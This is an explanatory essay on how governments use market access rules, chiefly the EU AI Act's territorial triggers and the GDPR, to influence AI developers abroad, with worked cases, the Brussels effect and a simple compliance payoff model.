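# Market access rules as a lever over AI developed abroad

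## What market access rules are and how AI is sold across borders

A market access rule is a legal condition that a seller must meet before offering a product or service to customers in a territory. Most such rules concern ordinary goods, such as car headlamps and toaster wiring. They bind foreign sellers as much as local ones, so they often change how people work in countries where the government that made the rule has no authority. Gauci's *The Softer Brussels Effect* gives the example of a router manufacturer in East Asia. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, the manufacturer will have to design its routers so that it can fix security flaws and supply updates over the long term. EU inspectors have no authority to demand this at the factory, but the manufacturer will comply because otherwise it cannot legally sell the routers in the EU.

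Governments have begun to set similar conditions on artificial intelligence. In China, every AI service open to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it launches. More than 700 generative AI models had completed that filing by the end of 2025, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other businesses can build into their products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation of how the model was trained, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. These duties all concern how the model was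 made, and that work may have ended months before the sale, on another continent.

### Rules on sale and rules on development

A rule on development governs how a model is built. It might require a licence before a company trains a large model, or cap the computing power a company may use for training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) listed among the options for governments a licence "to develop and/or deploy frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the day. Any country can require a licence for deployment on its own territory, but a licence for development has little effect unless the developer works there. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, propose an international agreement under which Washington and Beijing would take the lead in limiting how large training runs can be and in restricting some research. Amodei (2026),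 Anthropic's chief executive, also looked to the developer's home country, proposing principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Only the state where the work is done can enforce a rule on development directly, because its inspectors can enter the data centre and its courts can compel the engineers. A home state can also act quickly. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon in June 2026 that barred it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said publicly that the order was a misunderstanding, but obeyed it the same evening. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable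 way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. General access returned on July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls.

That order concerned distribution, not training, so it was an export control. But it relied on the same power over people and premises that a government would need to enforce a training licence, and the governments of countries that buy AI from abroad don't have that power. A ministry in Brasília or Nairobi could order an American company to stop a training run, and the company could ignore it. The ministry can, with some effect, bar the company from selling the resulting model in Brazil or Kenya unless it meets certain conditions.

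### Who builds and who buys

Few governments are in Washington's position. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credited the United States with 50 of the notable models that appeared in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The small numbers are imprecise because the dataset is hand-picked and a model whose authors work in two countries counts for both, but the gap between the top two and the rest is far too wide for that to matter.

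Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance—Part 1*, describe the result as a division between "developer states", of which they find perhaps two to four, and "deployer states", which is nearly everyone else. A deployer state has hospitals, banks and schools that use the models, and it bears whatever harm follows, but the decisions about what to train and how to test it fall somewhere else. (The United States and China are buyers too, each of the other's models.)

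A government in that position could try to build its own models instead, and Stanford HAI reports that more and more governments are pursuing such "sovereign AI" strategies. But much of this national effort starts from foreign models. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Adapting Qwen gives a country control over the finished product, and perhaps a better fit with its languages, but it leaves the original training in China. So for most governments that care how the most capable models are made, setting conditions on their sale remains the closest substitute for regulating their development.

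### Four routes from a foreign model to a user

How well the substitute works depends a good deal on how a model arrives, because that determines which companies a government can press. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* mentions software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as routes. The law firm BCLP's summary, *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, adds cloud services, chatbots and mobile apps. These routes fall into four groups according to who stands between the developer and the user.

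The most familiar way to sell AI across borders is through a consumer app or website. A person types a question into a chatbot, and the question travels to servers that the developer owns or rents, often in another country. The model stays on those servers, and only the answer comes back. If the person uses a phone app, it usually comes from Apple's or Google's app store, and the store's owner can remove the app in one country and leave it up in others. If the person uses a browser, there is no store, and the only company involved that is certain to have a presence in the person's country is the internet provider.

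Businesses and programmers more often use an API, a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a host's servers. This has become the most common way to release a model. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which 45 were released through an API. A customer can open an account directly with the developer, which involves few intermediaries besides the internet provider and the payment processor. Or the customer can go through a cloud host, a company that rents out computing and also offers other firms' models. Anthropic's models are sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as by Anthropic itself. Cloud hosts of that size generally have offices and large contracts in the countries where they sell, which the developer may not. Resellers, which buy access and sell it on, add another layer.

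The third route runs through a downstream company, a business that builds someone else's model into its own product. Hacker and colleagues name Salesforce and SAP, which put such models into other firms' sales and accounting software. A clerk who clicks "summarise" may not know whose model wrote the summary. The user deals with the downstream company, which is often a local business with staff, premises and a bank account in the territory. That company is also the developer's customer, and can be made to switch suppliers.

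AI also crosses borders as a download. Training a model sets the values of a very large collection of numbers, its weights, which hold what the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. A website has to host the file, but once a user has a copy, neither the host nor the developer is needed to run the model. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release in 2025. The day after the American order against Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model called GLM-5.2 in this way and advertised it as offering access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser read the release as a reply to Washington, though the order can have influenced at most the timing and the sales pitch, because a model takes much longer than a day to build. The selling point was still sound, since a business that holds the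 weights can keep running the model whatever the American government, the Chinese government or Z.ai later decides. That also makes this route the hardest for sales controls to reach.

One model can reach customers by several of these routes at once. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests along to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to the same two writers. Customers could have downloaded the weights, but they chose to use the models on someone else's servers, which saves them from buying hardware and again places a company between them and the model. If a government persuades an app store to drop a chatbot, that does not affect the API or the downloadable copy.

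### Making a rule and enforcing it

Suppose a country bans toys with small loose magnets, and a shop abroad keeps posting them to customers there. Parliament can write the ban to cover the shop, a power lawyers call jurisdiction to prescribe. But the country's officials cannot search the shop's stockroom or seize the cash it holds, because both are in another state. The power to carry out the law, called jurisdiction to enforce, has to be used at home, where customs officers can seize the parcels, a court can freeze money that a local payment firm owes the shop, and the police can arrest the owner if he visits. Online AI services don't pass through customs, so the easiest of these measures is unavailable, and the others depend on the people or assets that the developer or its business partners have in the country.

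International law restricts where a state can enforce its laws more tightly than it restricts which conduct those laws can cover. The classic statement of this difference comes from the Lotus case. In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus struck a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the authorities arrested the officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and tried him for manslaughter. France objected that Turkey had to point to some rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. The Permanent Court of International Justice, then the world's court for disputes between states, disagreed in 1927. It held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it, but that states have wide discretion to apply their own laws, in their own courts, to things that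 people do abroad. Later lawyers have argued for tighter limits on that discretion, usually some real connection between the state and the conduct. An offer of sale to the state's own residents is a very clear connection.

Turkey could arrest Demons because he was on its territory. If the Lotus had docked at a French port instead, the same Turkish law would have covered him, but Turkish police could not have arrested him. Many AI developers are similarly out of reach of countries whose laws cover them. Hacker and colleagues make this point about small states in particular, which usually cannot reach either the people responsible for a breach or the company's assets.

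*Global AI Governance—Part 2* (2024) recommends that states that rely on AI developed abroad begin by regulating the downstream companies at home. A regulator needs no foreign help to fine a local firm. The local market is also likely to have many firms, and those that obey the rules have an interest in reporting rivals that do not. This seems right, but the paper acknowledges that downstream companies cannot deal with every risk. A firm that adds a chatbot to its accounting software can check how the chatbot answers customers, but it cannot see what the developer trained the model on or fix a dangerous ability that the developer failed to test for. Dealing with those problems requires pressure on the developer.

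### The chain from law to conduct

Four conditions have to hold for that to happen. For example, a country might want every model sold to its residents to be tested before release for whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

To influence a developer abroad, a market access law must cover it even if it has no office in the country, as the AI Act covers companies outside the EU that place models on its market. The developer also needs a reason to comply, most simply that its sales in the country are worth more than the tests cost. It may even run the tests for every market at once. This is one form of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, which *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) discusses. If the developer neither complies nor leaves, the government needs a way to force it, such as a fine it can collect or an intermediary it can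 order to cut off the service. Finally, the law must cover the conduct that worried the government. Even a law that is fully obeyed may miss the danger if the developer tests the version it sells but runs a stronger, untested one in its own laboratory.

A market access rule fails if any one of the conditions it depends on fails, however strong the others are. A fine of billions adds no pressure if no court can collect it and the company has no sales to lose. Developers who are willing to comply may never test a rule's enforcement, so the rule can look effective for years because of companies that would have behaved well anyway.

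A developer can also respond to a market access rule by leaving the market. This largely achieves the government's aim if it wanted to keep an untested product away from its residents, provided nobody brings the model back in by another route. But it fails if the government wanted the developer to test the model, because the developer keeps selling the untested model elsewhere, and residents remain exposed to whatever people in other countries do with it.

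## How a law comes to apply to a developer abroad

Any law that applies to foreign companies has a clause on territorial scope, which sets out the facts, called triggers, that bring a company under the law. An office in the country is the oldest trigger and causes little argument. For a developer with no office, lawmakers have to choose another, such as an offer to residents or a product that reaches them. A narrow trigger lets a developer stay outside the law by arranging its sales carefully, while a wide one covers thousands of firms that have never considered the country. The EU has used both kinds, in two laws that usually both apply to a foreign chatbot company.

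### The GDPR: offices, offers and monitoring

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, governs the handling of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A chatbot company handles a great deal of this data, including account details, the questions people type, and the names and facts about people in its training text.

Article 3 of the GDPR covers a company with an establishment in the EU if it handles personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, even if the local office never handles the data itself. In the 2014 Google Spain case, decided under an older privacy law with the same wording, Google ran its search engine from the United States and its Madrid subsidiary only sold advertising. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied to the search engine because the advertising made it profitable. An AI developer whose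 only presence in Europe was a sales office in Dublin would be in much the same position.

A company with no establishment in the EU comes under the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people who are there, even free of charge. Under Recital 23, it must be apparent that the company "envisages" serving people in at least one member state. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they cannot create duties by themselves.) A website that is merely accessible in the EU does not meet the test, but prices in euros or ordering in a member state's language point towards an offer. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, told the Italian data protection authority in January 2025 that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered the company to stop handling Italian users'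 data.

The GDPR also covers a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU, even if it offers them no goods or services. European regulators used this rule against Clearview AI, an American firm that built a face-search engine from photographs on the web. The rule would also cover a developer that profiles its European users. It is less clear whether collecting web pages to train a model counts as monitoring the people who appear in them.

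A foreign chatbot falls under the GDPR fairly easily, but the law deals only with personal data. A developer could comply with every article and still release a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities.

### Placing a system or model on the EU market

The AI Act's main trigger, placing a product on the market, comes from product safety law. Article 2(1)(a) of the current text (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*) covers providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. A model is the trained component. An AI system is a finished product, such as a chatbot app, that usually combines a model with an interface and other software. Providers are also covered if they put a system into service in the EU, either by supplying it directly to a user there for first use or by using it there themselves. Article 2(1)(b) adds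 deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use an AI system in their work, if they are established or located in the EU.

"Placing on the market" means making the system or model available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act does not cover research and testing before then, and it exempts some open-source releases.

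These definitions were written for physical products, and applying them to a model on a server takes some interpretation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) first give a rough test for what counts as such a model. The developer must have used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it, and it must be able to generate language, or generate images or video from text. The guidelines then list the usual ways of placing a model on the market, including through an API, as a download, or built into a chatbot or phone app. These count as long as the developer is offering the model in the EU for the first time.

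A developer that builds its model into its own product takes on two sets of duties when it sells the product in the EU. As the provider of a system, it may have to tell users that they are talking to a machine. As the provider of a model, it must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training material. If it instead supplies the model to a downstream company in the EU, it keeps the duties for the model and the downstream company takes on those for the system.

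The last example on the list does not involve supplying the model to anyone. In the Commission's view, a developer still places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

### When only the output reaches the EU

Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies more broadly. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", even if the system itself stays abroad. Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so the clause could apply to a credit score, a shortlist of job applicants or a picture.

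The European Commission's *Recital 22* gives the lawmakers' reason for the output trigger, which concerns outsourcing. Suppose a French bank lawfully sends its loan applicants' data to a contractor in Nairobi, which runs a credit-scoring system on its own machines and sends back the scores. Nobody has placed the system on the EU market or used it there, yet the scores determine whether people in Lyon get loans. Without the output trigger, the bank could avoid the Act's rules on high-risk uses by moving the work offshore. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026), a study of four African countries, describes similar cases, such as a recruitment ranking made in Johannesburg for an employer in the EU. It argues that the clause could still apply even if a person in the EU reviewed the output, since the output would still inform the decision.

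The EU AI Act's output trigger covers foreign providers and deployers when their system's output is used in the EU, but its drafting is awkward. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a system on the EU market or puts it into service. On a strict reading, a foreign developer that does neither is not a provider, so the trigger could only reach deployers. The Commission does not read the Act that way, and Recital 22 would make little sense under the strict reading.

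General-purpose models are outside this trigger. *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* (Bartylla) points out that Article 2(1)(c) mentions only AI systems. *EU AI Act unpacked #3*, by the law firm Freshfields (2024), adds that the roles of deployer, importer and distributor also exist only for systems. This is partly because the Commission wrote the output trigger into its first draft in 2021, and the chapter on general-purpose models came later, during the negotiations. The limit also suits most of the duties. The rules on systems depend on what someone uses the system for, and a score that decides a loan in Lyon is used in the EU wherever the computer is. The rules on models mostly concern documents that the developer owes to regulators and to businesses that build on the model, and if nobody in the EU receives the model, there are no such businesses there. This reasoning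 is weaker for the most powerful models, because their developers must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, which could reach Europeans by any route.

### Must the developer intend the output for the EU?

Recital 22 extends the Act to foreign companies to the extent that their output is "intended to be used in the Union", but the article itself does not require that intent. In *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, Hickman and Harper (2024), lawyers at White & Case, give an example of what would follow if courts applied the article as written. A graphic designer in the UK uses an AI tool to make a logo for a customer in Morocco, who later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. The designer is now subject to the Act without knowing it. A contract forbidding use of the logo in the EU would not help, because the customer could break it. The GDPR, by contrast, applies only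 to companies that have themselves directed some activity at people in the EU.

Bartylla, a legal researcher at Marburg, traces the mismatch to the negotiations. The European Parliament put the intention requirement in the operative text, but the final compromise moved it to a recital. Bartylla thinks the mismatch matters less than it appears to, since whoever uses an output nearly always knows that they are using it in the EU. The harder case is the provider, which has no say in where its customers send their output but bears most of the duties. Bartylla argues that EU law's principle of proportionality should excuse a provider that has done everything reasonable to keep its output out of the EU, for instance by putting warnings in the system.

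The place where a system's output is used can be unclear even when everyone's intentions are plain, and Bartylla proposes a test that is not in the Act itself. For outsourcing, the question is whether giving the client the system would have placed it on the EU market. If a company abroad uses the system for its own purposes, such as screening applicants at its foreign headquarters for a job in Germany, Bartylla would first look to any EU law that already regulates the activity, such as the GDPR or banking law, and apply that law's territorial limits. Where no such law exists, the output would count as used where the affected person is, unless the system controls physical surroundings, such as the cooling in a data centre, in which case its output is used only on the spot.

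The European Commission has since moved some way towards the recital. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) concern Article 50, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content and deployers to label deepfakes. Under these guidelines, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the rules if its system is not on the EU market. A foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that people in the EU will receive the output, but not if the output reaches them through channels it could neither foresee nor control. The British designer would probably not be covered, but someone who posts a deepfake on the open internet would be, even if they were thinking only of viewers at home.

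That is a test of foreseeability, which is wider than intention and much narrower than the article's literal wording. It covers the offshore contractor that worried the lawmakers and leaves out people who could not foresee their work reaching the EU, so it seems the interpretation the law is most likely to settle on. But the guidelines deal only with Article 50 and do not bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority over how the law is interpreted. Descriptions of the trigger still differ. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), describes Article 2(1)(c) as covering output intended for the EU. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, describes the trigger without mentioning intention.

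### What the Digital Omnibus left alone

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act but left Article 2(1) and the definition of placing on the market unchanged. A foreign developer therefore comes under the Act by the same routes as before. The changes to the rest of Article 2 concern how the Act fits with other EU laws on product safety and privacy.

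The Omnibus did change the duties of developers covered by the law. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can breach the ban without intending its system for that purpose, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A foreign company that sells an image generator in the EU comes under the ban through the existing market trigger.

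### Triggers in South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Competition law similarly applies to foreign companies whose price-fixing affects the domestic market. The Act can apply to a developer that has placed nothing on the Korean market, and it does not distinguish between a system and its output. The Korean rule is therefore at least as broad as the EU's, and its shorter wording leaves less room for legal dispute.

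The UK's Online Safety Act, which deals with harmful content, applies to a service if it has a significant number of UK users, if the UK is one of its target markets, or if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to think that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. The last test can cover a foreign service that has few British users and never sought any. But the main duties apply only to search services and to services on which users encounter one another's content. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that a chatbot could be covered if it searched the web or let users share its output, so a chatbot that did neither was left out. China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public inside the country.

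### Four sales from Hangzhou

A developer in Hangzhou with no office in Europe and a model well above the Commission's threshold might reach European customers in four ways: (a) an app in German, (b) an API open to all countries, (c) a Singapore firm's product that contains the model and is sold in France, and (d) a report that the model writes outside the EU for a Spanish client. Each case is considered separately here because a model enters the EU market only once. If the developer already sells the app in Germany, it has the legal duties for that model whatever happens in the other three cases.

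Case (a) is easy because the developer offers a service to people in the EU, so the GDPR applies, and it has placed both a system and a model on the EU market. If the developer offered the app only in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, the use of German would leave some room for argument. A listing in the German or Austrian app store removes that doubt.

Case (b) is less certain because the developer has not aimed the API at anyone in particular. The Commission's list includes APIs only where they make a model available on the EU market, and *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that it is unclear how courts will read those words. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, counts a supply only when the product is "intended for end use on the Union market". An API with English documentation, prices in dollars and no European customers arguably fails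 that test.

In practice, the doubt would not last long. Once a company in Lyon opens an account and builds the model into its software, the developer has supplied a downstream company in the EU and the market trigger applies. So a developer that wants to stay outside the Act has to turn European customers away, and not advertising to them is a poor defence. The GDPR may not reach the developer directly, since its customers are mostly businesses. But a European business that sends personal data through the API must have a contract that requires the developer to protect the data.

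In case (c) the developer has sold nothing in the EU. It supplied a model to a firm in Singapore, which built a product and sold it in France. The Singapore firm is clearly the provider of the product. The output trigger does not apply to the developer, because it covers systems and the developer supplied only a model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines close this gap by treating the model as placed on the EU market once the product is. The developer then counts as the model's provider, unless it has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", as some licences do. If it has, the Singapore firm becomes the model's provider and must provide a summary of training material it has probably never seen. The Singapore firm can also become the provider of a new model by heavily altering the original. The Commission's rough test is whether the alteration used more than a third of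 the computing used to train the original.

The Commission's guidelines take a bold reading of the Act. The Act requires a supply "for distribution or use on the Union market", and a developer that sold a model to a customer in Singapore may not have had the Union market in mind. A developer that ignored the guidelines would be taking a risk, because the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act, but the Court of Justice could well read the definition more narrowly.

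In case (d) the developer keeps the model in Hangzhou, uses it to write a report and emails the report to a client in Madrid. This fits the output trigger almost perfectly, because the report is content and the client uses it in Spain. The developer also knew where the report was going, so the dispute over intention does not arise. (If an unconnected consultancy had used the developer's system to write the report, the consultancy would be covered as the deployer, and the developer might escape coverage because it could not foresee the use.) The developer's duties may be light. For a market survey, the main one is to put a machine-readable mark on the text. If the report ranks job applicants, much heavier duties will apply from December 2027, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The developer could not avoid them by calling its system general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft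 Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses.

In case (d), it is unclear whether the developer also owes the duties for general-purpose models. The output trigger does not create them, but the developer has used the model internally to provide a service to a third party, which matches the last example on the Commission's 2025 list. On that reading, emailing a single report would place the model on the EU market, although nobody in the EU has had access to it. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, doubts that the natural meaning of "placing on the market" extends to internal use. If the Court of Justice rules that it does not, a developer abroad could sell a model's output throughout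 the EU without owing the Act's duties to document and test the model.

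## When foreign developers choose to comply: the Brussels effect

The AI Act can cover a developer in Hangzhou that ignores it. But Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce the rules behind it. The usual explanation for this is the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how EU rules spread to other markets without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. A foreign company changes its product to keep its European customers, and often finds it simpler to sell the changed product everywhere.

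The Brussels effect has two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules to customers outside the EU although no law there requires it. In the de jure form, foreign legislatures pass laws modelled on the EU's. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already bears the cost of an EU rule may lobby its own government to impose the same cost on its rivals. But either form can occur without the other, so each needs its own evidence. A developer that follows the AI Act only for its European customers complies with the law but is not an example of either form.

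### Bradford's five conditions

*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) lists five conditions that must all hold before a market has this kind of influence. The first is size, because a company will only adapt its product for a market it wants to keep. The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers, but it is still a minority of the world's business. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) noted that Europe brought in less than 18 percent of revenue on Google's app store in 2018, and less than 11 percent on Apple's. If AI subscriptions follow a similar pattern, keeping access to Europe is worth substantial but limited effort to a large developer.

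The government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the skill and legal power to apply the rules. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The office has the legal power, but the skill is harder to acquire because judging whether a developer has tested a model properly takes the kind of engineers that developers also want to hire.

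The Brussels effect requires EU rules to be stricter than those elsewhere, because companies would otherwise meet them anyway. They are plainly stricter than the rules American developers face at home. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House on audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. But the EU's rules are less strict for now, since the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

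Bradford's fourth condition is that the people or things a rule targets cannot move away. Investors can move their money abroad if a government regulates banks too heavily, but consumers stay where they live. The AI Act's reach depends on sales to people in the EU, so a developer cannot escape it by moving its offices or data centres. However, customers can switch to another product. Siegmann and Anderljung point out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that if compliance makes a product worse or more expensive, and customers are quick to give it up, the European market shrinks and a company has less reason to stay.

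Last, splitting the product by region must be difficult or expensive. Bradford considers this condition the most important in the theory because it explains why a company follows some European rules worldwide and others only in Europe. Sometimes the law prevents a split. For example, two global companies cannot merge in America while remaining separate in Europe, so a European veto stops the whole merger. Sometimes the technology prevents it, and often a second production line costs too much.

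AI only partly meets the last condition, that a product be hard to vary between markets. Training a large model is so expensive that no developer wants to do it twice, so a rule that affects training, such as a duty to respect a European publisher's refusal to let its text be used, tends to affect the single model that everyone receives. The software around the model is easy to vary. A developer can show a notice to users in Spain but not in Mexico, or switch off a feature in one country. The AI Act contains duties of both kinds, so its effects abroad will probably be uneven.

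### Comply, withdraw or ignore

Before a company decides what to do in the rest of the world, it must choose whether to comply in the market that made the rule, withdraw from it, or keep selling there and ignore the law. Let π be its yearly profit from that market before compliance costs, C the yearly cost of complying, and F the fine for ignoring the law. Let p be the chance that the regulator imposes and collects the fine, and q the share of profit the company loses if the government cuts its access to the market. Complying earns π − C, withdrawing earns 0, and ignoring the law earns (1 − q)π − pF.

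The figures below are illustrative, in millions of euros, with C = 6 and F = 15.

| π | p | q | Comply | Withdraw | Ignore | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 14 | 0 | −2 | Comply |
| 20 | 0 | 0.1 | 14 | 0 | 18 | Ignore |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −4 | 0 | −11 | Withdraw |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −4 | 0 | 1.8 | Ignore |

A company for which the market is worth 20 million complies when the regulator can probably collect a fine and can cut off half its profit there. If the regulator can collect nothing and can barely disrupt its sales, the company does better by ignoring the law. A company for which the market is worth only 2 million never complies in this example, because complying costs three times that much, so enforcement only determines whether it leaves the market or keeps selling illegally.

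Complying beats withdrawing if π is greater than C, and it beats ignoring the law if C is less than qπ + pF. Under the second condition, fines and blocking can substitute for each other. If p is 0.8, the expected fine is 12 million, which is already more than the cost of complying, so the regulator doesn't need to block anything. If p is zero, only the threat of losing access can make a company comply, and that threat works best on the companies that earn the most. A company earning 20 million would comply only if it expected to lose more than 30 percent of its profit, whereas a company earning 200 million would comply to avoid losing just over 3 percent.

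Under the actual law, fines also grow with the company. The maximum for breaching the AI Act's transparency duties is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros faces up to 300 million. Compliance costs grow much more slowly, because documenting a model costs about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million. This alone would lead large developers to comply more often than small ones, provided that p and q are above zero. The actual values of p and q depend on whether a regulator can collect money from a company with no local office, and on whether app stores and internet providers will cut off a service.

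The formula leaves out some things that matter to companies. A developer may not know C in advance, because the rules are new and the regulator has not yet interpreted them. Its own government may also object to its complying, as the US government has at times. But Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that AI companies benefit from regulation, because customers who cannot judge an AI product may trust one that a regulator has accepted. For a company selling to hospitals or banks, that trust could offset much of C.

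### One version or two

A company that complies in Europe will offer the strict version worldwide if maintaining a separate version would cost more than offering the strict one where the law doesn't require it. Suppose a separate version costs 4 million a year to maintain. The company will run one version if the strict version costs it 1 million in extra work and lost sales outside Europe, and two if it costs 9 million.

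Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, calls this mechanism the cost-based California effect, after the belief that carmakers build all their American cars to California's emission standards to avoid making two kinds. Frankenreiter adds that this works only if a single product can be legal in every market. Meeting the EU's documentation rules does not satisfy China's rules on what a chatbot may say, and a chatbot tuned for China's rules would appeal to few customers elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to have little de facto influence because foreign companies already make separate products for it.

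Frankenreiter also tested whether American websites extended the GDPR's protections to Americans. When the GDPR came into force in May 2018, Google and Facebook promptly changed their privacy policies for users everywhere, which many commentators took as typical. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites, in weekly versions where possible, from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were popular in the United States and run by companies outside the EU, and the rest were popular sites in Germany and Britain. Between April and July 2018, the average privacy policy grew by about 17 percent on the American sites and about 60 percent on the European ones.

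Longer policies do not necessarily give Americans more rights, since a company can add a paragraph that applies only to Europeans. So Frankenreiter had the policies of 150 of the American sites, chosen at random, read by hand and scored against nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have one's data erased. In October 2018, 52 of these sites (34.7 percent) met more than half of the requirements for their European users, but only 10 (6.7 percent) did so for their American users. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites but not on its American one. Pinterest used one policy for everyone but reserved some rights for Europeans.

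This is good evidence that splitting was cheap, at least for rights that exist on paper. Frankenreiter then checked which of the 70 sites that had strengthened protection for anyone treated Americans and Europeans alike. If companies were avoiding the cost of two versions, single policies should have been most common among sites with many European visitors and among small sites, which can least afford two systems. But the share of European visitors made no significant difference, and large sites were more likely than small ones to have a single policy. Dating and adult sites, whose users have obvious reasons to care about privacy, were also more likely to have one. Reputation seems to explain these results better than cost does, and large companies may also have hoped to discourage their own government from regulating them.

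The study has limits that bear on AI. It measured promises in privacy policies, which a company can easily confine to one region. Changes to how a website is built are harder to confine, and Frankenreiter cites work by Peukert and colleagues showing that websites everywhere cut back on outside service providers after the GDPR took effect. The study also had no comparison group of websites that the GDPR could not have influenced, so other causes are hard to rule out. And it gave a small blog the same weight as Google, although four of the five largest online services did apply the GDPR globally. In AI, where a handful of developers make the most capable models, the choices of the largest companies may matter more than the average. But a company that voluntarily offers one version everywhere can later stop doing so. Airbnb offered deletion of personal data to all its users in April 2018, and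 in January 2019 restricted the offer to "certain jurisdictions".

### What forecasters expected of the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung, who analysed the Commission's original proposal for the EU's AI Act, thought both forms of the Brussels effect likely for parts of the Act. They gave most weight to the cost of making separate versions for different markets. This cost is higher when a rule affects an early stage of development, because a company must then maintain two sets of technology from that stage on. They expected developers of medical devices, software for managing workers and some legal software to sell EU-compliant versions abroad, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, where products already differ by country. They also thought that developers of large models adapted for many purposes might follow EU rules everywhere, because they would want the products built on their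 models to be legal in Europe.

Engler was more sceptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, but agreed that makers of physical products such as machinery would often adopt one standard, since a second production line is expensive. Engler noted that foreign companies and governments would help write that standard through international bodies. For services such as recruitment, whether firms applied EU rules worldwide would depend on how their software was built. LinkedIn runs on a single worldwide network of users, so Microsoft, its owner, would find it hard to apply EU rules to only part of it. A firm that builds a separate hiring tool for each client, using local data, could follow the Act for its European clients and skip costly steps, such as human oversight, for the others. Engler thought the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine would spread furthest,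 at least on websites, because it costs almost nothing.

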